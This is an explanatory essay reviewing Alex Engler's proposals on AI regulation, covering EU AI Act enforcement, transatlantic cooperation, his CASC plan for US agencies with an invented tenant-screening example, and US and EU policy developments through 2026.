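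The first item went worst. The Office of Management and Budget had given agencies until May 2021 to submit plans setting out their powers over AI and the rules they intended to make. Engler later cited a December 2022 Stanford University report that found only five of 41 major agencies had done so. He thought even that count was generous, because only the Department of Health and Human Services had written a thorough plan, which covered its authority under 12 statutes.

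He was nevertheless optimistic in February 2022, when he wrote *The EU and U.S. are starting to align on AI regulation* for Brookings. The Federal Trade Commission had begun work on a rule covering AI discrimination and fraud, the EEOC had announced its initiative on hiring, and five financial regulators were asking banks how they used AI. Several critics of harmful AI had joined the Biden administration. Since the EU might need years to enforce its Act, Engler thought the United States could be ahead in many practical areas. But he did not expect the two sides to write consistent rules unprompted, and he noted that a 2009 analysis had found thousands of regulatory differences and other non-tariff barriers between them.

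Engler wanted governments to prevent new differences, because attempts to remove old ones had gone badly. They could agree on definitions of AI, share information between standards bodies and connect regulators working in the same field. Later they might test new systems together. The natural place for this was the EU-US Trade and Technology Council, a forum of senior officials that first met in Pittsburgh in September 2021. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a set of recommendations to the council, Hamilton (2022) credits a background paper by Engler.

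Engler also contributed to the Forum for Cooperation on AI, which Brookings and the Centre for European Policy Studies ran for officials and experts from seven governments, including those of the EU and the US. He co-wrote its October 2021 report on international cooperation. In a later brief for the Forum, Joshua Meltzer and Aaron Tielemans of Brookings (2022) thought the Act more likely to have a Brussels Effect than Engler did.

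In 2022 Engler had counted American initiatives, but by April 2023 he had changed his assessment and was asking which of them could bind a company. Brookings' *The EU and U.S. diverge on AI regulation* compares the Act with two American documents, the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and a risk framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). All three called for accuracy, safety, security, non-discrimination, transparency, explanations and privacy. The Act would let European regulators enforce all these principles in every high-risk field, whereas no American agency could enforce all of them in any field.

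He compared the two sides by type of application, as they stood in April 2023:

| Application | EU | US federal government |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, education and lending | Human involvement in significant decisions under the GDPR; quality standards, risk management and compliance checks in the draft AI Act | A patchwork of measures by agencies with existing powers |
| AI in consumer products | New AI standards within existing product approval | Separate steps by the regulators of medical devices, vehicles and consumer goods |
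| Chatbots | Disclosure in the draft AI Act | None |
| Social media feeds and moderation | Transparency and access for researchers | None |
| Online marketplaces | Limits on platforms that favour their own products | None |
| Generative AI | Quality and risk-management duties under discussion | None |
| Face recognition | Restrictions in the draft AI Act; fines under the GDPR | Public NIST tests of accuracy and fairness |
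| Targeted advertising | Limits on profiling, a ban on targeting children, and a GDPR fine for Meta | Individual lawsuits, including one over discriminatory housing advertisements on Meta |

Engler left out the American states, so the right-hand column omits laws like California's on undisclosed bots.

He urged the US government to make agencies write the missing plans, give them the staff and subpoena powers they needed, and pass a law on online platforms. He wanted the EU to let regulators tailor the high-risk requirements to each field, which would improve the Act and make it easier to match with American rules. He also asked the EU to open its standards work to foreigners and publish the standards for free. He wanted the two sides to share knowledge between their regulators' staff and build open-source tools together.

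The Trade and Technology Council had by then produced a joint plan for measuring trustworthy AI, a pilot project on privacy-protecting technologies, and a report on AI and jobs. Engler considered these some of the council's most concrete results. But the plan committed the United States and the EU to little beyond shared terminology, work on standards and a list of emerging risks, and the council had no clear way to cooperate on platforms. Burwell (2022), in *Chasing Transatlantic Alignment on Digital Issues*, likewise found that the two sides shared the world's largest digital market but not an approach to regulating it.

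### Enforcement and the trilogues

The Parliament, the Council and the Commission began their final negotiations, known as trilogues, in June 2023. Public debate centred on what the Act should ban or cover. In Brookings' *Key enforcement issues of the AI Act should lead EU trilogue debate*, Engler argued that these choices would matter little if nobody could enforce the rules.

The Parliament wanted one main authority in each country. The Council and the Commission would have let governments divide the work, so that a labour agency could oversee hiring software and an education ministry could oversee exam scoring. Engler usually preferred regulators who know their field, but he saw a trade-off here. One authority could recruit experts more easily and coordinate with its counterparts abroad, though different agencies would then judge a biased algorithm and a biased manager in the same office.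 The final Act lets each country choose, provided that it names at least one market surveillance authority and a single point of contact.

Engler was more critical of the plan for outside reviewers, called notified bodies. Ten of the draft's 85 articles dealt with them, yet most companies could declare their own compliance, which was faster and carried no risk of a negative review. He wrote that independent review was never strictly required, but he overlooked an exception for biometric systems, whose providers must use a notified body if they have not fully applied official standards or if none exist. The final Act keeps both this exception and self-assessment for hiring, education and lending.

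Because there was so little outside review, Engler wanted public authorities to have stronger powers. He supported the Parliament's proposals for unannounced inspections and access to trained models. Under the final Act, authorities can inspect without notice and examine training data. They can demand source code if other checks are not enough. For high-risk systems, however, the Act mentions access to trained models only in the procedure for notified bodies.

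The Act lets people harmed by AI complain to an authority and ask for an explanation of a high-risk decision, but the negotiators dropped the Parliament's proposal for a right to go to court when an authority leaves a complaint unresolved. In 2025 the Commission withdrew a separate directive that would have made it easier to sue for damage caused by AI. Engler had warned against relying on individual lawsuits, because few victims can afford a specialised lawyer even if they learn that an algorithm harmed them.

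His last concern was expertise. Germany was struggling to hire technical staff for its ministries' data labs, and the country's leading master's programme in the field, which Engler had helped to set up at the Hertie School, took 20 students a year. Among the EU's five most populous countries, only Spain seemed well prepared. Many governments later missed the August 2025 deadline for naming their authorities. *Responsible Enforcement Will Be Critical to AI Act's Impact* (2024), published in The Regulatory Review, describes the work of three Groningen scholars who also urged the EU to take enforcement seriously.

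### The forecasts in 2026

In July 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main duties for high-risk systems. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the duties will apply to hiring, lending and the other listed uses from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. They will apply to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

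Missing standards were one of the main reasons. The Commission requested them in May 2023, but the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026. The Commission wanted to tie the new dates to the standards' readiness, but legislators chose fixed dates, as A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains. Fixed dates help companies plan, but they may come before the standards are ready.

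Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the delay only gave the EU more time, because the Act still demands too much of high-risk systems. Engler's advice not to rush looks sound after these delays, though a later vote would not by itself have produced the standards any sooner. He was also right that serious enforcement would take years. In 2022 he noted that most of the large GDPR fines came roughly two years after that law began to apply. At the same pace, large fines for high-risk AI would begin around the end of 2029.

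Three of his four forecasts about companies therefore remain untested. The exception is the chatbot notice, which EU law has required since 2 August 2026, according to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Even here the evidence is hard to interpret, because Utah, Maine and California have their own disclosure laws, and a notice on an American website may have nothing to do with the EU law.

Companies have also proved more willing to treat Europe separately than Engler expected platforms to be. In September 2024 LinkedIn disclosed that it was training text-generating models on its members' data, but it left out members in the EU, where privacy law was stricter, until November 2025. This didn't involve its job-matching algorithms, which have to work across borders, but it shows that LinkedIn can separate its data by region. In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold its next models that handle both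 images and text from the EU, citing unpredictable regulation. Engler's comparison of offering one version of a product with offering two leaves out the option of withholding it, whereas Siegmann and Anderljung allowed for companies abandoning the European market.

Foreign governments have copied parts of the Act. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, sets requirements for "high-impact" systems, and Brazil's Senate passed a risk-based bill in December 2024. A Canadian bill with a similar category lapsed in January 2025. Britain has not passed a general AI law, and Japan's 2025 law sets no penalties. In the United States, Colorado passed a law on high-risk systems in 2024 but postponed it before it took effect, and Virginia's governor vetoed a similar bill in 2025.

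This record fits Siegmann and Anderljung's forecast of partial imitation. It gives little support to the commercial mechanism Engler described, in which companies that already follow EU rules lobby other governments to match them. Technology companies in the United States have mostly lobbied against such laws. The high-risk duties have not yet taken effect, so these companies have no European procedures to protect, and the mechanism may not have had time to work.

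Cooperation between the two governments has declined. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance called for faster AI development. The Center for American Progress cites the speech as a sign of growing distance from Europe. The Trade and Technology Council held its sixth ministerial meeting in Leuven, Belgium, in April 2024, and the Trump administration has not revived it. Engler considered direct exchanges between regulators in the same field the most important form of cooperation, and those regulators no longer have the council as a forum.

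## A plan for US agencies and the move to the White House, 2022 to 2026

In October 2022 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which sets out five principles for AI systems that affect people's rights and opportunities. These systems should be safe and effective, avoid discrimination and protect personal data. People should know when a system is being used to assess them and why it produced its result, and they should be able to reach a human who can override it.

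Engler thought the Blueprint's principles were sound, though not binding. In *The AI Bill of Rights makes uneven progress on algorithmic protections*, published by Brookings that November, he was impatient with critics who called the document toothless. OSTP has no power to regulate companies, so the Blueprint's effect would depend on the agencies that do.

Several agencies were making progress. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) had declared that lenders must explain a refusal even when an AI system made the decision. The Department of Health and Human Services was reviewing racial bias in health care algorithms, and the Federal Trade Commission had begun work on a rule about commercial surveillance. But nobody was dealing with the algorithms that set college prices, and the Department of Labor's only project on worker surveillance concerned union organising. Federal law enforcement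 was almost entirely missing, and the Blueprint opened with a disclaimer that further weakened its principles for the police.

Engler still preferred this piecemeal approach to a single set of rules. His main example was the automated valuation model, software that estimates house values and tends to make larger errors in mostly Black neighbourhoods. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) was leading a plan against unfair appraisals, and the plan treated the software as one part of the problem. He expected agencies to work harder on problems they had chosen themselves, and to learn by taking on one kind of system at a time. He warned that the AI Act might suddenly give European regulators oversight of an entire sector.

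Engler wanted the White House to coordinate the agencies and press the slow ones, and he thought it had done this badly. For example, a 2020 order required civilian agencies to list the AI systems they used, but the instructions called only for each system's department, name and description. Most departments supplied nothing more, so the public could not learn where the data came from or what a system predicted. In December 2022 he said the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights was not enough, according to TechTarget's *Stakeholders want more than AI Bill of Rights guidance*.

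### Subpoenas and binding rules

Engler set out his alternative in *A comprehensive and distributed approach to AI regulation*, which Brookings published in August 2023. He proposed a law that would give two new powers to about 15 agencies, including HUD, the CFPB and the EEOC.

One was the administrative subpoena, which lets an agency demand evidence without first asking a court. Agencies could use it to obtain code, data, trained models and documentation from the companies that make or use an algorithmic decision-making system (ADS). They could also interview the people who built the system. Engler defined an ADS as any computational process whose results form part of a decision, so the term covers a simple decision tree as well as a large language model.

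The other power was to write binding rules for a whole category of ADS, such as software that reads résumés. To do so, an agency would give the category a new legal status, the Critical Algorithmic Systems Classification (CASC). It would have to show that the category met three criteria:

- **Risk of harm.** The systems can endanger access to health care, equal opportunity in areas such as jobs, housing and credit, or access to essential services.
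- **Extent of impact.** Taken together, all the systems in the category affect either a large number of US residents, for which Engler suggested perhaps 500,000, or more than 25% of a specific group, such as a protected class or an occupation.
- **Existing authority.** The systems affect something that Congress has already asked the agency to regulate.

The agency could then set rules on eight qualities, choosing those that addressed the risks it had found:

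- disclosure that a system is in use;
- an explanation of its results;
- the chance to see and correct the data it uses;
- accuracy and robustness, with testing before and during use;
- non-discrimination;
- data privacy;
- a human alternative for people with a reasonable case for one;
- storage of data, code, models and documentation.

The proposal would have closed some gaps in existing law. The EEOC could act against an employer that used discriminatory software, but not directly against the vendor that made it. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act likewise did not cover companies that sold credit scores. Engler wanted to regulate vendors because a few of them supply many employers, lenders and landlords.

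He left out medical devices and cars, which have their own regulators, and most systems that governments build for themselves. He also excluded software that developers release as open source or share for free, which fits his position on the AI Act. But in a footnote he excludes open-source systems altogether, then says that the aim is to cover commercial use. An employer that screens applicants with a free tool is using it commercially, so the law would have had to specify whether the employer must follow the rules.

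### An example: screening tenants

Many landlords use software that scores applicants on their income, credit and rental history. Ordinary tenant screening would probably meet the threshold of 500,000 people, so a narrower product is a better example of how the 25% test works. Suppose four companies sell software for screening applicants for wheelchair-accessible apartments. All the figures below are invented.

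Engler's process has four stages. In the first, HUD discovers and documents the category. Applicants have complained that the software rejects people who live on disability benefits. The subject is within HUD's authority because HUD already enforces the Fair Housing Act.

HUD next investigates the market by subpoenaing the companies' models and records of past applications and interviewing their staff and some landlords. It must give them notice, protect the applicants' private data and keep trade secrets confidential. HUD finds that two products count wages as income but ignore benefits, and that all four sometimes match an applicant with a stranger's eviction record. Together, the four products scored 60,000 wheelchair users in the past year.

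The third stage is the rulemaking. HUD can easily show its own authority and a risk to housing access, but 60,000 people are far fewer than 500,000, so it has to rely on the 25% test. If 200,000 wheelchair users applied to rent a home that year, the software scored 30% of them and the category qualifies. If the 60,000 should instead be compared with all 600,000 wheelchair users in the country, including those who did not move, the share is only 10% and the category fails. Engler's phrase "specific affected population" does not settle which comparison is right, and a vendor would have good reason to take the question to court.

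If HUD succeeds, it publishes a draft rule, considers public comments and issues a final version. The rule might require landlords to disclose the software and explain rejections, and let applicants correct eviction records. It might also require vendors to test for discrimination against disabled people and keep their models for three years. HUD leaves data privacy out of the rule because it has found no problem with it.

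In the last stage, HUD uses further subpoenas to check that the vendors comply. If a vendor still ignores disability benefits, HUD can sue to stop the practice, win compensation for rejected applicants and seek a civil penalty.

The CFPB already enforces the credit reporting law that lets tenants dispute errors in screening reports. Engler wanted only one agency to hold CASC powers over each category, so HUD and the CFPB would also have to agree on which of them would hold those powers over tenant screening, or work on the rule together.

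### One AI regulator or many

Others wanted a new agency. In May 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the Senate for one that would license the most capable models. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent body to license advanced general-purpose models and some high-risk uses, such as face recognition.

Engler objected that a central regulator would split responsibility for a single decision. If a landlord rejected an applicant after reading a software's score, HUD would be responsible for the landlord's judgment and the AI regulator for the score. "That's not going to work very well," he said in FedScoop's *A new idea for AI regulation*. The AI regulator would also know less about housing than HUD does. As landlords left more of the decision to software, the regulator's workload would grow and HUD's would shrink, even though fair housing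 law had not changed.

This is a good argument for decisions that a regulator already oversees when people make them, but it does not apply to the training of a large model, which no existing agency supervises. Engler accepted this. He told FedScoop that his plan did not deal with the existence of large AI models or with online platforms, and that a central body might be useful for both. His plan would cover a language model only when someone used it for a decision such as hiring or lending.

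A central regulator also has an advantage in recruitment, as Engler recognised when he discussed enforcement of the AI Act. Fifteen agencies would each need a team of data scientists, and the government has trouble hiring enough for one team. He suggested more money, better hiring programmes and a central pool of experts whom the agencies could consult. The pool would help agencies that want to act, but it would do little about those that had ignored the White House's request for AI plans.

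### The drawbacks Engler conceded

Engler wrote in *Proposing the CASC* (2023), a shorter version of his proposal for Tech Policy Press, that he did not consider the idea the best possible solution and that most of the experts he had consulted didn't either. They would have preferred to update each civil rights and consumer protection law to cover decisions made by software. Congress could then write one provision for credit scores and another for job tests, instead of applying the same eight qualities to everything.

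He thought this was politically unrealistic. It would take an enormous amount of work, and some civil rights groups might oppose it, because reopening a law in Congress would give that law's opponents a chance to weaken it.

CASC rules would also be slow. Engler cited a 2009 study by the Government Accountability Office, which examined 16 federal rules and found that they had taken four years on average. That is as long as a presidential term. A rule begun in September 2023 would have been due in September 2027, well into the next administration, and lawsuits could delay it further. He suggested a faster procedure and an exemption for the subpoenas from the Paperwork Reduction Act, which makes agencies seek approval before they collect information from many companies. Congress could also order rules for a list of systems, or write a test that would oblige an agency to act. (The paper first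 called for "formal" rulemaking, which involves hearings like trials. Engler had not meant this, and Brookings later removed the word.)

Rulemaking can be slow even when Congress orders it. In 2010, Congress told financial regulators to set quality standards for the valuation models used in mortgage lending. Six agencies finished the rule in 2024, and it took effect in October 2025. The rule also supports part of Engler's case. Congress had listed four standards, including protection against manipulated data, and let the agencies add others. They added one on discrimination, which is the kind of adjustment Engler wanted agencies to be able to make.

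Because an agency has to show that a category already affects many people, CASC rules would always come after the harm. Engler presented the threshold partly as a benefit to small companies, which could develop a new kind of system, such as a new way to screen tenants, before any rules applied. But the threshold depends on how many people the whole category affects, not on how many customers each company has. A start-up selling another résumé scanner would therefore face the same rules as the largest vendor from its first sale.

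To protect people in the meantime, he suggested universal rights to disclosure, non-discrimination and honest advertising, which people could sue to enforce. Two months earlier, in his essay on enforcing the AI Act, he had warned that few victims can afford such lawsuits. The two views are compatible if lawsuits are only a supplement, but lawsuits might be the main protection when a new system has no CASC rules.

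Engler told FedScoop that he expected some congressional offices to consider the plan seriously, since the Senate was about to hold a series of forums on AI. Congress has not passed anything like it.

### At the White House

Engler was still at Brookings when he gave that interview in September 2023, and he joined the White House later that year. Public staff lists do not show which office he worked in. He is not on the science office's list for 2 October 2023 (OSTP, 2023) or the White House list for 1 July 2024, which includes staff of the domestic and economic policy councils (White House, 2024). He is also not on the list of political posts that the Government Publishing Office (GPO, 2024) issued that December. The GPO list does not name everyone, however, and he may have joined the science office after October 2023. Similarities between his proposals and the Biden administration's later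 policies are therefore not evidence that he worked on those policies.

### Biden's order and its repeal

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023 that required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests and directed agencies to apply their existing powers to AI in their own fields. HUD, for example, had to explain how the Fair Housing Act applies to tenant-screening software, and published guidance in spring 2024.

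This was the sectoral approach without the new powers. HUD could explain the law to vendors, but its guidance could not require them to keep or hand over their models. The order did get some agencies to do good work. In Brookings' *One year later, how has the White House AI Executive Order delivered*, the economist Aaron Klein called the Treasury's response "the gold standard". Center for American Progress' *Taking Further Agency Action on AI* also covers what agencies could do under existing laws while Congress failed to act.

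President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the EEOC removed AI guidance that same month. Binding rules would have lasted longer, because an agency can remove guidance quickly but usually has to go through another rulemaking to repeal a rule. The slow procedure that Engler listed as a drawback therefore also protects existing rules. But it cannot make an agency enforce them. In February the acting head of the CFPB told its staff to stop most of their work, and Engler's plan gave nobody else the power to enforce CASC standards. The universal rights that he added as a remedy would have been more useful here, because people could have gone to court without an agency's help.

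### Limits from the courts

In June 2024, the Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* ended the rule that judges should accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. Since 2022, the Court had also required agencies to have clear permission from Congress before deciding questions of great economic and political importance.

These rulings make it riskier to regulate new software under old laws, as the Biden administration was trying to do. They strengthen the case for a law like the one Engler proposed, in which Congress would state plainly that agencies may regulate such systems. They would also make his loose definitions a bigger problem. In the tenant-screening example, a judge would decide what "specific affected population" means without having to defer to HUD. Engler had noticed the problem and suggested that Congress define "risk of harms" and the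 other terms more precisely.

The same week, the Court ruled in *SEC v. Jarkesy* that people accused of fraud by the Securities and Exchange Commission have a right to a jury if the agency seeks a civil penalty. The ruling threatens agencies' power to impose fines through their own judges. It would matter less for CASC rules because Engler expected agencies to enforce them through litigation.

### State laws and the 2026 bills

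Congress had passed no general AI law, and several states wrote their own. The Trump administration has tried to stop them. On 11 December 2025 it ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, in an order listed as "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for AI" on its AI website, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that by June 2026 Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council was among the staff pressing for federal law to override state AI laws.

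Scientific American's *The White House Wants an AI Fast Lane* reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, asked for a single national rule book at a House hearing in January 2026. He also indicated there that regulation by sector could be viable and necessary, according to IAPP's *How OSTP's Kratsios views future of US AI legislation, NIST's role*. This resembles Engler's approach, but Engler wanted sectoral agencies to have more power over companies and did not propose removing state laws. If Congress overrode those laws without giving the agencies new powers, a rejected tenant could have less protection than before.

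Federal policy has since concentrated on the most capable models. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order on overseeing them, less than two weeks after postponing a similar one, as O'Brien (2026) reported in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*. Developers may voluntarily let the government examine a model before its release, and they need no licence. In *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026), Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics praised this restraint but warned that the voluntary review could in practice become a condition of release and favour established companies.

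Three proposals in Congress would go further. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, published in Transformer in December 2026. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. None of the three would override stronger state laws, and none has passed.

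Engler's case against a central regulator barely applies to these bills, because they cover the large models he left out of his plan. A Commerce Department regulator could check whether a model helps people build weapons while HUD continued to oversee landlords. The bills conflict more with his defence of open-source release, because a regulator whose approval is required for advanced models could block their publication.

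A central regulator would also be exposed to political pressure. Officials at the Commerce Department's AI safety centre, which is nominally independent, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). A new regulator in the same department could receive the same request. Spreading the work among agencies has not prevented such pressure either, since one administration changed the course of both the EEOC and the CFPB within weeks.
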